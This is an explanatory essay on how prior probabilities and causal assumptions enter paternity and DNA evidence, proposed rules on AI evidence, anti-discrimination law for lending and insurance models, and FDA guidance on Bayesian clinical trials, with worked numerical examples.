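| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7% | 94% | over 99.99% |
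| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 13% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.003% | 1.5% | 99.7% |

In Thomas's case, no plausible prior would have changed the conclusion, because the likelihood ratio was so large, not because a 50% prior is neutral. The expert also said that his method made the prior "effectively zero", but a prior of zero would have made the posterior zero too. The appeal judges repeated the "no effect" claim with approval, so a lawyer could now cite it in a case with a likelihood ratio of 28, where it would be seriously misleading.

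The expert introduced the prior a second time through his wording. He said Thomas was 287 million times more likely to be the father than a random man was. The ratio compares how probable the genetic results are under each hypothesis. It equals the odds of paternity only if the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand.

With ratios this large, laboratory error can matter more than the prior. If the chance of a false match from swapped samples is 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio cannot be much above 10,000, however rare the genetic profile is. With a prior of 1%, the posterior would then be about 99%. The expert in *Thomas* testified that he had found no errors in the testing.

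### New York's 95% threshold

A legislature can make a prior part of the law without mentioning it. Since 1994, New York law has presumed that a man is the father if blood tests indicate at least a 95% probability of paternity, though he can try to rebut it. The statute does not give a prior, but in *In re M. v. Marvin S* (Jurow, 1997), a family court judge inferred that legislators had the laboratories' usual 50% in mind and allowed its use even though the man had a fertility problem.

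On that reading, the 95% threshold is a likelihood ratio of 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05). With a 10% prior, the test would need a ratio of 171. A result like Spann's, with a ratio of 28, would therefore trigger the presumption with a 50% prior but not with a 10% prior. A 50% prior also gives every man whose ratio is above 1 a probability of paternity above 50%, which on paper is enough to win an ordinary civil case. Ira Ellman and David Kaye made a similar criticism in 1979.

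The likelihood ratio in the New York case was 49,111. The man's expert, David Bing, thought the fertility problem justified a prior of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a posterior of 83%. The mother's expert, Clifton Harris, said the posterior would stay above 99% even with priors close to zero. The judge found Harris more convincing, but both experts used the same formula, and Bing's arithmetic was correct. The posterior falls below 99% once the prior is below about 1 in 500.

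Bing's prior was the weak point because he considered only the fertility problem, although he conceded that exclusive sexual contact would raise the prior considerably. Low fertility makes a pregnancy less likely, but a pregnancy had already happened, so the question was who else could have caused it. Both parties agreed that they had sex around the time of conception, and the judge believed the mother's testimony that there had been nobody else. Stronger evidence can justify a different result, as in the earlier North Carolina case *Cole v. Cole*, where the courts rejected a 95.98% probability of paternity because there was strong evidence that a vasectomy had left the man sterile.

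### A convention, a table or no prior

A conventional prior makes results comparable between laboratories and spares their staff from judging whether witnesses are telling the truth. With modern DNA tests, it seldom changes the conclusion. It is easiest to defend in routine child-support cases, where a legislature can set a threshold with the convention in mind and the man can still present other evidence. Laboratories should still call it a convention, because it isn't neutral about the facts of any particular case.

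A table of priors lets jurors find the row closest to their own view and see how much the choice of prior matters. The Oregon Supreme Court required one in *Plemel v. Walter* (1987), with priors from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Massachusetts' highest court considered the 50% assumption a "basic flaw" but rejected tables as "unduly complicated". It left defence lawyers to raise the problem in cross-examination, which depends on the lawyer understanding the formula.

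The range of priors in the table matters too. For a ratio of 28, the New Jersey court's suggested priors of 10% to 90% give probabilities of paternity from 76% to 99.6%. Jurors might conclude that Spann was probably the father whatever they thought of the other evidence, because the table would omit the 1% prior, which gives a probability of 22%.

The law professor Laurence Tribe raised broader objections in 1971, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey summarises. Jurors might count the blood test twice, once in their own prior and again through the formula. The benefits office made the same mistake when it took its prior from claims that already had a mismatch. Jurors would also have to assign a probability to the defendant's guilt before hearing the defence. The court was inclined to think good instructions could deal with these problems.

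Giving only the likelihood ratio avoids both problems and keeps experts within their expertise. But jurors must then combine the ratio with the other evidence themselves, which many will find hard. The prosecutor's and defence lawyer's fallacies both start from a bare statistic. The New Jersey judges saw this difficulty as the reason to show jurors a calculation.

For a ratio of 28, a table of priors that extends to 1% or lower looks better than the alternatives. For a ratio of 287 million, jurors would probably learn more from a clear explanation of laboratory error and close relatives than from any choice of prior. The courts made these rules for laboratory tests, but a benefits office could present a fraud score the same way, by showing caseworkers the posterior for each of several priors.

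### Calculating the whole case

Some experts have gone further and applied Bayes' rule to all the evidence in a case. In the English rape case *R v Adams*, the prosecution relied on a DNA profile that it said 1 in 200 million people would share. The victim had failed to pick out Denis Adams at an identity parade, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The statistician Peter Donnelly, testifying for the defence, showed jurors how to combine this evidence using Bayes' rule.

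In his illustration, Donnelly set the prior at 1 in 200,000, based on the number of men in the area. He treated the victim's failure to identify Adams as nine times as probable if Adams was innocent, and the alibi evidence as twice as probable if he was innocent. Together these reduced the odds of guilt to about 1 in 3.6 million. The DNA evidence then raised them to 55 to 1 in favour of guilt, a probability of 98%. The defence also disputed the DNA figure. If 1 in 2 million people shared the profile, the same calculation would give a 36% probability of guilt.

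The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial in 1996, partly because the trial judge had not told jurors how to weigh the evidence if they did not want to use the formula. At the retrial, jurors received a questionnaire to guide them through the calculation and again convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal upheld that verdict in 1997 and said that experts should not encourage juries to put numbers on non-scientific evidence unless the case has special features. English courts still hear likelihood ratios for DNA evidence.

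A Bayesian network allows a more careful analysis of a case like this, because its graph shows which items of evidence depend on each other. Multiplying separate likelihood ratios, as in Donnelly's illustration, assumes that the items are independent once guilt or innocence is known. But whoever builds the network specifies nearly everything, including the prior, the arrows and the credibility of each witness.

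Dutch courts have no juries, so professional judges would have to assess a Bayesian analysis of a whole case. They received such analyses in the reopened Breda Six murder case and in a case about a series of arsons in Oosterland. Henry Prakken, a specialist in legal reasoning, studied the experts' exchanges in both cases. Such disputes are often about where the numbers came from and whether the evidence was independent. These questions concern the specifier's judgement more than mathematics.

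Norman Fenton, David Lagnado and colleagues have proposed a less arbitrary starting point, the opportunity prior. They estimate how many people could have been at the scene at the time of the crime and give each an equal prior. They applied it to another Dutch murder case, Simonshaven, as an academic exercise. This ties the prior to evidence about the case, though somebody still has to decide how large an area and how long a period to count.

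### Assumptions inside DNA software

Crime-scene DNA is often a mixture from several people, with parts of each profile missing. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele compare possible combinations of profiles and calculate a likelihood ratio. This fits the proposed division of labour, since the court still supplies the prior probability that the suspect contributed. But programmers and analysts must make other assumptions, such as how many people contributed, how often a genetic marker fails to show up, and how to separate a weak signal from noise.

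These choices can change the result greatly. In *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, William Thompson (2023) examined a US federal case in which analysts ran both programs on the same evidence. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of the hypothesis that the suspect had not contributed. TrueAllele's ratios for the same hypothesis ranged from 1.2 million to 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson traced the gap to differences in modelling, thresholds and estimated mixture proportions. With an even prior, STRmix's result implies a 4% chance that the suspect contributed, while TrueAllele's implies a chance of less than one in a million.

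Defendants have asked for the source code to check such assumptions, with mixed success. In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its Forensic Statistical Tool to a defence team. The team's reviewer found that the program dropped some data from its calculations, which users would not necessarily know. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court gave the defence access to TrueAllele's source code under a protective order. A year later, in *People v. Wakefield*, New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele although the defence had not seen the code. The program's developer had testified, and the court did not accept that the code was itself a witness whom the defendant had a right to confront.

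### The proposed federal rule on AI evidence

US federal courts already test the reliability of expert testimony, including testimony based on software, under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. But in an abstract that Solum published in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School points out that when nobody calls an expert, no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

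The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, revised proposed Rule 707 in May 2026 after public comments. The revised rule would require a party offering AI output to show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. The party would also have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

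The draft's explanatory note asks judges to consider several points that bear on built-in assumptions:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether reviewers independent of the developer have evaluated it and can get access to it
- whether someone can reproduce or audit the output

The draft does not specify who should supply a prior, and it would not apply when an expert presents the result, as in the paternity cases. A judge could still use the listed questions to find out where a program's prior came from.

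The rule is not in force. Some public commenters argued that there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee decided to have technical experts examine its revised draft before publishing it for another round of comments. The Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting, then sent the proposal back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

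LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

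## Which causal pathways the law allows a decision to follow

Rules of evidence influence how a prior reaches a jury. Other laws restrict which causal pathways a decision can follow. Some forbid decision-makers to use a trait such as sex, and others limit their use of things that sex influences, such as income. Analysts can use data to estimate how much each pathway contributes to a disparity, but somebody has to decide which pathways are allowed.

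### Three routes from sex to a loan

A hypothetical bank approves 67% of the men who apply for a loan and 52% of the women. Its model starts every applicant at a 30% chance of approval, then adds 5 percentage points for being a man, 30 for a high income and 20 for a salaried occupation. Among the men, 60% have a high income and 70% have a salaried occupation, compared with 40% and 50% of the women. The example assumes that income and occupation do not influence each other and that there are no hidden common causes.

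Sex then influences approval in three ways:

- directly, which accounts for 5 points of the gap
- through income, which accounts for 30 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 6 points
- through occupation, which accounts for 20 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 4 points

Each figure is a path-specific effect, the change in the decision when a trait changes along one pathway but keeps its actual value along the others. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) describe the calculation in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. The analyst works through the graph in causal order and carries the change in the trait only along the chosen arrows. For the income pathway, the analyst gives the bank's female applicants the incomes they would have had as men and keeps everything else the same, which raises their approval rate from 52% to 58%.

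Path-specific fairness requires the barred pathways to have no such effect:

average of D(Π, a′) given W = average of D given W

Here D is the actual decision, Π is the set of barred pathways and a′ is the other sex. D(Π, a′) is the decision a person would get if sex changed along those pathways only, and W is whatever characteristics the rule uses to group people. If the law bars only the direct pathway, the bank can comply by dropping the 5 points for men.

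Counterfactual fairness is stricter. It bars every pathway at once and compares people who share all their recorded characteristics, X:

average of D(a′) given X = average of D given X

To apply this, the bank would need to know what share of its low-income women would have had a high income as men. Its figures fit any share from a third to all of them. The share is a third if every high-income woman would also have had a high income as a man, and it is all of them if none of the high-income women would. A low-income woman could therefore lose anywhere from 10 to 30 points on average through the income pathway, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the range. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) prove in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that analysts cannot generally make this comparison from observational data, even with the correct graph. The 6-point average for all women does not have this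 problem.

Once the bank has its three figures, somebody still has to decide what to do with them.

| Pathways ruled admissible | Gap the bank may keep | Gap it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 15 points |
| Income | 6 | 9 |
| Occupation | 4 | 11 |
| Income and occupation | 10 | 5 |
| All three | 15 | 0 |

The data are the same in every row. Someone who thinks lenders should consider an applicant's ability to repay will probably accept the income pathway, but someone who sees unequal pay as an injustice may object to a bank letting it affect loan decisions.

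The specifier can also change the figures by choosing which variables to include. If the bank's analysts leave occupation out of the graph, the 4 points attributed to occupation become part of the direct effect, which rises to 9. A reviewer might then accuse the bank of favouring men more heavily than it does.

### Legal doctrines as arrows

US discrimination law has two main doctrines. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group. A defendant can justify such a rule by showing business necessity, for example that a hiring test measures something the job requires.

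Plečko and Bareinboim map disparate treatment onto direct effects, and disparate impact onto indirect and spurious ones. A spurious effect arises when a trait is correlated with another influence on the decision but does not cause that influence. For example, China's one-child policy mainly affected cities and shifted the sex ratio there towards males. A lender that favoured city applicants might then approve a larger share of men than of women, although being a man does not cause anyone to live in a city. They treat business necessity as a list of variables through which a disparity is allowed. Their procedure estimates the three effects and tests whether each one is zero, except where the list allows a disparity.

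A simplified version of a well-known dispute over graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s illustrates the need to distinguish causal pathways. In one model, the university ignores sex, but men apply more often to science departments, which admit more of their applicants. In the other, the university ignores the choice of department and favours men. Both models produce a gap of 14 percentage points, so the gap alone cannot distinguish them, even though disparate treatment explains none of it in the first model and all of it in the second.

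The mapping is useful but leaves out some of the law. A lender that chose occupation as a criterion to exclude women would be committing disparate treatment, even though the effect is indirect. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, an employer can be liable if sex was one "motivating factor" among others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, therefore consider the direct effect an incomplete version of the statute's test at best. Even when a Title VII employer shows business necessity, workers can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt, and a list of permitted variables does not include such alternatives.

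According to *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023), societal consensus and legal requirements usually determine which causal pathways a decision may follow, but the choice is less settled in their examples. In the 2022 paper's analysis of pay among US government employees, a data scientist decided that differences linked to age, race and nationality were not discriminatory. Men in that analysis earned about $14,000 a year more than women, and the estimated direct effect of sex was about $10,000.

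The same two researchers have also published three analyses of COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. Each analysis imagines a different court ruling:

| Paper | Influences the imagined court allows | Influences it bars |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Age, prior offences, severity of the charge | Sex, juvenile record |
| 2023 | Age, sex | Race itself, juvenile record, prior offences, severity of the charge |
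| 2024 | Age, sex, juvenile record, prior offences, severity of the charge | Race itself |

In the 2023 analysis, race indirectly affected the tool's predictions by about 8 points, through criminal records and charges, which broke the imagined court's rule. Under the 2024 ruling, an indirect effect is not in itself a violation. The researchers call their 2023 choice arbitrary, which is acceptable for a demonstration, but a real court would have to justify preferring one of these lists.

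### What a cut-off adds

Ruling a pathway admissible does not determine how large a disparity it may produce. In the 2023 paper, Plečko and Bareinboim propose that the pathway's effect on the prediction should equal its effect on the real outcome. If women's lower incomes reduce their repayment rate by 2 points, the bank's model may predict a 2-point difference along that pathway, but not a 5-point one.

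This helps explain an old conflict between two definitions of fairness. Statistical parity requires the same average prediction for both groups. Predictive parity requires people with the same prediction to have the same average outcome in both groups, so that men and women with a predicted repayment rate of 90% repay equally often. A model cannot satisfy both unless the outcome is unrelated to the trait. In the researchers' account, barring every pathway leads to statistical parity, allowing every pathway leads to predictive parity, and allowing only some falls between the two. Someone still has to decide which pathways to allow.

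*Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) uses an invented employer to show how turning predictions into decisions can widen a disparity. In the past, the employer hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. A model trained on those decisions accurately gives each woman a 49% chance of being hired and each man a 51% chance. If the employer then hires everyone with a chance of 50% or more, it hires all the men and none of the women, widening the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

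The researchers distinguish two kinds of permission. Under weak business necessity, a prediction may reflect the existing disparity, but the cut-off may not change that disparity. Under strong business necessity, the cut-off may change it by any amount. A statute that only lists permitted variables leaves open which kind applies. In the 2024 COMPAS example, the hypothetical court forgot to address this point, and the tool's challengers prepared to raise it at the next hearing.

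The benefits office's referral threshold also widens the gap between regular and irregular workers. At the 10% prior, the office refers every regular worker with a mismatch and no irregular worker with one. A court might object to that difference even if it had approved work pattern as an input.

### When the law writes part of the model

Some laws specify the model's factors directly. California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires car insurers to base premiums on three factors, in decreasing order of importance: driving safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience. The state's insurance commissioner may allow other factors that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss. Even if the driver's neighbourhood is the best predictor in an insurer's data, the insurer must give it less weight than the three required factors.

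Even this order, which the voters chose, left officials a good deal to interpret. In the 1990s the commissioner let insurers average the weights of the optional factors, so a single optional factor, such as location, could outweigh a mandatory one. A state appeal court upheld the method in 2000, and a later commissioner ended it in 2006. Sex remained an optional factor until another commissioner removed it starting in 2019.

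In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Union's Court of Justice stopped insurers from basing premiums on sex. An EU directive banned different premiums for men and women but let countries make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Without requiring proof that the insurers' statistics were wrong, the court struck down this exception, with effect from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit and so worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment.

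The ruling still allowed sex to affect premiums indirectly. In guidance published later in 2011, the European Commission said that car insurers could charge more for powerful engines, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, but could not use a driver's height or weight, which would mainly be a stand-in for sex. The guidance makes a causal distinction between factors that affect risk themselves and factors that predict it only through their association with sex.

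US credit rules bar lenders from using sex to assess creditworthiness. They also rule out a particular causal assumption, that people in a certain group are likely to have children and lose income as a result. Lenders may not use statistics about that likelihood, even if they are accurate.

In employment cases, courts often determine which pathways are allowed by deciding which variables a statistician may control for. Controlling for a variable means comparing people who share the same value of it, which removes any disparity that runs through it. If the invented bank's lawyers control for income and occupation, the gap falls from 15 points to 5. Controlling for both is reasonable if the law allows both pathways, but it could hide discrimination if the bank helped create the differences in income and occupation, for example by underpaying female employees who now want loans.

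In *James v. Stockham Valves* (1977), the company explained the lower pay of Black workers partly by their merit ratings. A federal appeals court pointed out that if supervisors were biased, their bias would enter the analysis through the ratings. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), female academics objected to an analysis of pay that controlled for academic rank. Another appeals court accepted the control because there was too little evidence that the college had discriminated when it awarded rank. Whether a variable is "tainted" by discrimination therefore depends partly on the facts about where it came from, and the answer can differ between two employers with identical pay data.

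*Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* proposes a similar test for US constitutional law, which usually forbids the state to use sex as a proxy for other traits. The Virginia Military Institute, for example, may not use sex to judge whether someone has the will and capacity to succeed there, though it may set different training requirements for men and women. The article argues that courts should ask why sex predicts the trait and, if past injustice is the likely reason, presume that using sex is unlawful. A court would then need evidence about causes further back than those most models' data cover.

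### Enforcement since 2025

Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has shrunk. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then decided to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact, and in November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove the doctrine from its credit discrimination rules. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

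The order could not remove the disparate-impact test from Title VII, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Workers can still sue under that test, and some states have similar laws. The repeal of the funding rules matters more, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce such rules, which leaves enforcement to the agency.

An indirect effect may therefore carry less legal risk for an American lender than it did in 2022, when Plečko and Bareinboim published their mapping, even if the size of the effect and the causal graph behind it have not changed.

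### Can sex change while everything else stays the same?

All of these calculations assume that an analyst can change sex, or one of its effects, without changing what the other variables mean. Causal modellers call this modularity, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that can be altered without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex and race.

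In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's first example, a graph has arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that "Catholic" would mean the same thing even if every Catholic went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead. But its meaning would change, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this relation constitutive rather than causal. Similarly, a water molecule's hydrogen atoms do not cause it to be water.

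Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then apply the argument to Berkeley, where standard graphs show sex causing the choice of department. In their view, the idea that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means as a social status, so sex is not a separate thing that comes first and causes the choice. For the same reason, the bank may be wrong to treat occupation as a later effect of sex if people regard some jobs as women's work. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would rather have diagrams of what makes up a social category, followed by an open argument about which practices treat its members wrongly.

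The objection matters less for the direct pathway in software, because a reviewer can change the sex recorded on an application, rerun the model and see whether the output changes, without any theory of what sex is. The objection matters more for the 6 points and 4 points that the bank attributes to income and occupation.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reply that causal models can represent constitutive relations if they describe the world at two levels. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because it is crimson and also because it is red. Nobody can change the colour from red to blue without changing the shade, so the two variables need separate graphs, linked by a rule for which shades count as red. The two graphs agree if changing crimson to cyan in one has the same effect as changing red to blue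 in the other.

In the same way, race can be a high-level variable made up of components such as ancestry, appearance, names and schooling. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers otherwise similar CVs with names typical of white or Black Americans, and the CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. On this account, changing the name is a way of changing race, as long as the two levels agree closely enough.

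Mossé and colleagues concede that somebody must still make normative choices, including which comparison matters. Changing an applicant's university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, would also change the race that employers probably infer, but the effect might differ from that of changing the applicant's name.

The US Supreme Court faced such a choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), about a man fired for being gay. The majority held his attraction to men fixed and compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, so it found sex discrimination. The dissenters instead held his homosexuality fixed and compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

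The reply shows that race and sex can be causes in a formal model, but it gives less support to the bank's three-way split. If occupation partly constitutes sex, the two belong at different levels. The bank can then no longer report 4 points as the effect of sex "through" occupation unless it states which bundle of characteristics counts as a change of sex and defends that choice.

### The cost of a causally fair policy

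Another objection concerns the consequences of obeying the causal definitions. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college with a limited number of places. Those with a stake in its admissions policy may weigh graduation rates and diversity differently, but none of them wants less of either. The researchers prove that a policy that must meet any of the common causal definitions is almost always "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning the college could choose another policy that all of these people would prefer, with more graduates and a more diverse class.

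"Almost always" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions arise only for a negligible share of the possible distributions of applicants. Under one prominent definition, a policy qualifies only if it admits every applicant with the same probability.

An invented example shows how a lottery can be worse on both counts. A college has 100 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups, a majority and a minority. Applicants with high test scores have an 80% chance of graduating, and the others have a 40% chance. High scorers make up 60 of the majority applicants and 40 of the minority applicants.

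| Policy | Minority students admitted | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50 | 60 |
| 49 high scorers from the majority; 40 high scorers and 11 others from the minority | 51 | about 76 |

The second policy does better on both measures by openly using group membership. It turns away 11 high scorers from the majority and admits 11 lower scorers from the minority. The theorem compares causally fair policies with unconstrained ones like this, which the law may not allow. The US Supreme Court ruled out most race-conscious college admissions in 2023, and the invented bank could not lawfully set a lower bar for women in the United States. A forbidden policy's better results are a good argument for changing the law, but they are of little use to a lender that has to obey it.

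The result also concerns causal fairness as a constraint on decisions, so path-specific effects are no less useful for finding out where a disparity comes from. An institution could use them for this and then search for a lawful policy that serves its purpose with less disparity. Title VII already encourages a similar search for alternatives.

### Choosing who chooses

In practice, four kinds of body decide which pathways are admissible.

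| Body | Legitimacy | Competence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature or voters | Strongest, since the public can replace lawmakers or vote directly | Good on broad principles, weak on formulas | Slow to act and slow to correct |
| Court | Independent and must give reasons, but usually unelected | Good at testing evidence in one dispute, dependent on the parties' experts | Slow, and only acts when someone sues |
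| Agency | Borrowed from the statute it applies | Best placed to combine legal and technical staff | Faster, but a new government can reverse it |
| Firm or public office using the model | Weakest, since it has a stake in the answer | Knows its own data and model best | Immediate |

Proposition 103 shows the strength and weakness of the first row. Its ranking of factors has a clear democratic basis and has lasted since 1988, but voters could hardly have decided how to average the weights. *Test-Achats* took effect eight years after the directive it corrected. The recent changes to disparate-impact enforcement show that agencies can act quickly, but also that their positions may not outlast an election.

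These differences suggest dividing the work among legislatures, agencies and courts. Legislatures are best placed to name forbidden traits and any pathway the public finds clearly unacceptable, as US credit rules do by barring assumptions about childbearing. Agencies can then turn those principles into instructions a builder can follow, including whether a cut-off may widen a permitted disparity. Courts are better suited to questions that depend on one organisation's history, such as whether its merit ratings are biased.

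No statute covers every variable, so the firm or office will still make many of the choices itself, as DWP did with its advances model. The organisation should at least record which pathways it allowed, who approved them and why, perhaps on a form like the Causal Card, so that a court or regulator can overrule a choice it might otherwise never notice.

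## What a reviewer can test in a prior and in a graph

A written record of an organisation's assumptions gives a reviewer something to test, but some assumptions can be tested more fully than others. A random sample of claims can show that a fraud prior is wrong, whereas two causal graphs that imply different policies may both fit every record an office holds.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains in some detail how drug companies should justify a prior in trials that support a drug's approval. The agency did not write it for automated decision support, and it does not cover causal graphs. The Federal Register (2026) invited comments until 13 March, and the guidance was still a draft when the FDA scheduled a webinar on it for 14 October, according to CITI Program's *Navigating the FDA Bayesian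 Draft Guidance*. The recommendations in the final version will not be binding.

### The company proposes, the agency reviews

The specifier in a trial is the sponsor, the company behind it. The sponsor chooses the prior, writes it into the trial protocol with evidence for each assumption, and sends the plan to the FDA early enough for staff to comment before the trial starts. It has to justify the prior for that particular trial, unlike a paternity laboratory, which uses a conventional prior of 50%.

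The sponsor also fixes in advance what will count as success. The usual form is:

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required posterior probability of a benefit. For example, a sponsor might need a 95% probability that the drug does better than a placebo.

An earlier trial of the same drug can supply the prior. The sponsor of Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeat infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*, used data from a mid-stage trial in the analysis of its final one, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. A company could borrow only from the trials that went well, so the FDA wants sponsors to set the rules for including studies before they search for any, to list the sources they left out and why, and to consider evidence that the drug may not work. The FDA also says that in some cases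 it may help to choose the borrowing method before seeing the results to be borrowed.

The borrowed data must also be relevant to the new patients. For two diabetes drugs, FDA reviewers accepted adult data in support of trials in children. They reasoned that the disease has a similar biological basis in both groups, although it progresses differently. This amounts to a causal assumption that the drugs affect blood sugar in much the same way in children as in adults, although the guidance includes no causal graph.

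### Sixty responders in 100, then eight in 20

Suppose that 60 of 100 patients responded to a drug in an earlier trial, but only 8 of 20 respond in the new one. The sponsor will declare success if the posterior mean of the response rate exceeds 50%. Does the drug succeed?

It depends on how much the earlier trial counts. The sponsor starts from a uniform prior, which treats every response rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then adds the earlier patients at some weight w between 0 and 1. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, gives the updating rule for yes/no outcomes, which amounts to counting. The uniform prior is worth one imaginary responder and one imaginary non-responder, so:

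mean response = (1 + 60w + 8) ÷ (2 + 100w + 20)

| Weight on earlier trial | Prior effective sample size | Mean response | Probability that the rate exceeds 50% | Responders needed in 20 | Chance of success if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 41% | 19% | 11 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 52 | 54% | 76% | 6 | 87% |
| 1 | 102 | 57% | 93% | 1 | over 99.9% |

With the same 20 new patients, the drug fails when the earlier trial has a weight of 0 and succeeds when the weight is 0.5 or 1. The result changes at a weight of 0.2, where the earlier trial counts as 20 patients, as many as the new one has. A stricter success criterion would move this threshold without removing the problem. If the sponsor required a 90% probability that the response rate exceeds 50%, the threshold would be just under 0.9. If it required 95%, the drug would fail even at full weight.

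The second column is the prior effective sample size, which expresses the strength of a prior as a number of patients. Ji explains that in this simple case it is the number of imaginary responders plus the number of imaginary non-responders. The FDA suggests comparing it with the size of the new trial. At a weight of 0.5, the prior supplies 52 of 72 patients' worth of information, or 72%. A reviewer can learn much more from that comparison than from the statement "we discounted the earlier trial by half".

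At full weight, one responder among 20 new patients would be enough for the trial to succeed. The FDA describes the same problem in trials with children, where undiscounted adult results would often overwhelm the children's data, whatever those data showed.

### How often the design would err

The last column of the table describes the design rather than the result, so a reviewer can calculate it before any patient enrols. For designs too complicated for a formula, the sponsor simulates thousands of trials under an assumed truth and counts how many end in the wrong conclusion. The FDA wants to see the simulation code as well as the results, and the scenarios should include one in which the drug does nothing for the new patients.

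Drug trials normally have to keep the rate of false positives at or below 2.5% when the drug has no effect. The FDA no longer insists on this when the prior carries real information, a change that Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek consider a major break with the past in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. They find it reasonable, because assuming "no effect" contradicts a prior based on trials that found an effect. The alternative is to average over a range of possible true effects, described by what the FDA calls a design prior. This is separate from the analysis prior, which the sponsor uses to interpret the trial's results.

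Suppose that half of all drugs like this one have a true response rate of 40% and half have 60%. At a weight of 0, about 86% of the drugs that succeeded would have the higher rate. At a weight of 0.5, only 53% would, so success would add almost nothing to what the agency already assumed. If instead 90% of such drugs have the higher rate, the figure at a weight of 0.5 rises to 91%, although neither the trial nor the analysis has changed. An optimistic design prior can make a lax design look reliable, so the FDA sensibly asks sponsors to try pessimistic ones too.

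*This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Scott Evans of George Washington University and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that the agency's guidance could endanger the objectivity of trials. They object in particular to priors specific to one sponsor and to assumptions that nobody can verify. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, replies that a prior rests on evidence too, and that the extra assumptions are needed to correct for noise and bias when data are poor. He agrees with Evans that sponsors should show the results with and without the informative prior side by side.

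That comparison would show everyone that the verdict in the example depends on the weight, but nothing in the two trials would show whether the right weight was 0.1 or 0.5. To choose it, someone who knows the disease has to judge how similar the two groups of patients are.

### When the prior and the data disagree

Prior-data conflict means that the new data would be surprising if the prior were right. A reviewer can look for it with a prior predictive check, which works out what data the model would produce under the prior and compares them with the real data. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, a software package for justifying priors, gives a simple version:

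z = (new result − prior mean) ÷ √(prior variance + sampling variance)

At full weight, the prior mean is 59.8% with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points. The new result is 40%, with a standard error of 11 points. That makes z about −1.65, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time. This is above the common 5% threshold, so by this check, the prior and the new result do not conflict.

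This result is not reassuring. The prior reversed the verdict on the drug, and the check missed the conflict because a trial of 20 patients has little power to detect one. With seven responders instead of eight, the probability would be 3% and the check would flag a conflict. With 40 responders in 100, the response rate would still be 40%, but the probability would fall to 0.4%. Discounting the earlier trial also makes conflict harder to detect, since a vaguer prior is compatible with more results. At a weight of 0.5, the trial with seven responders would just pass.

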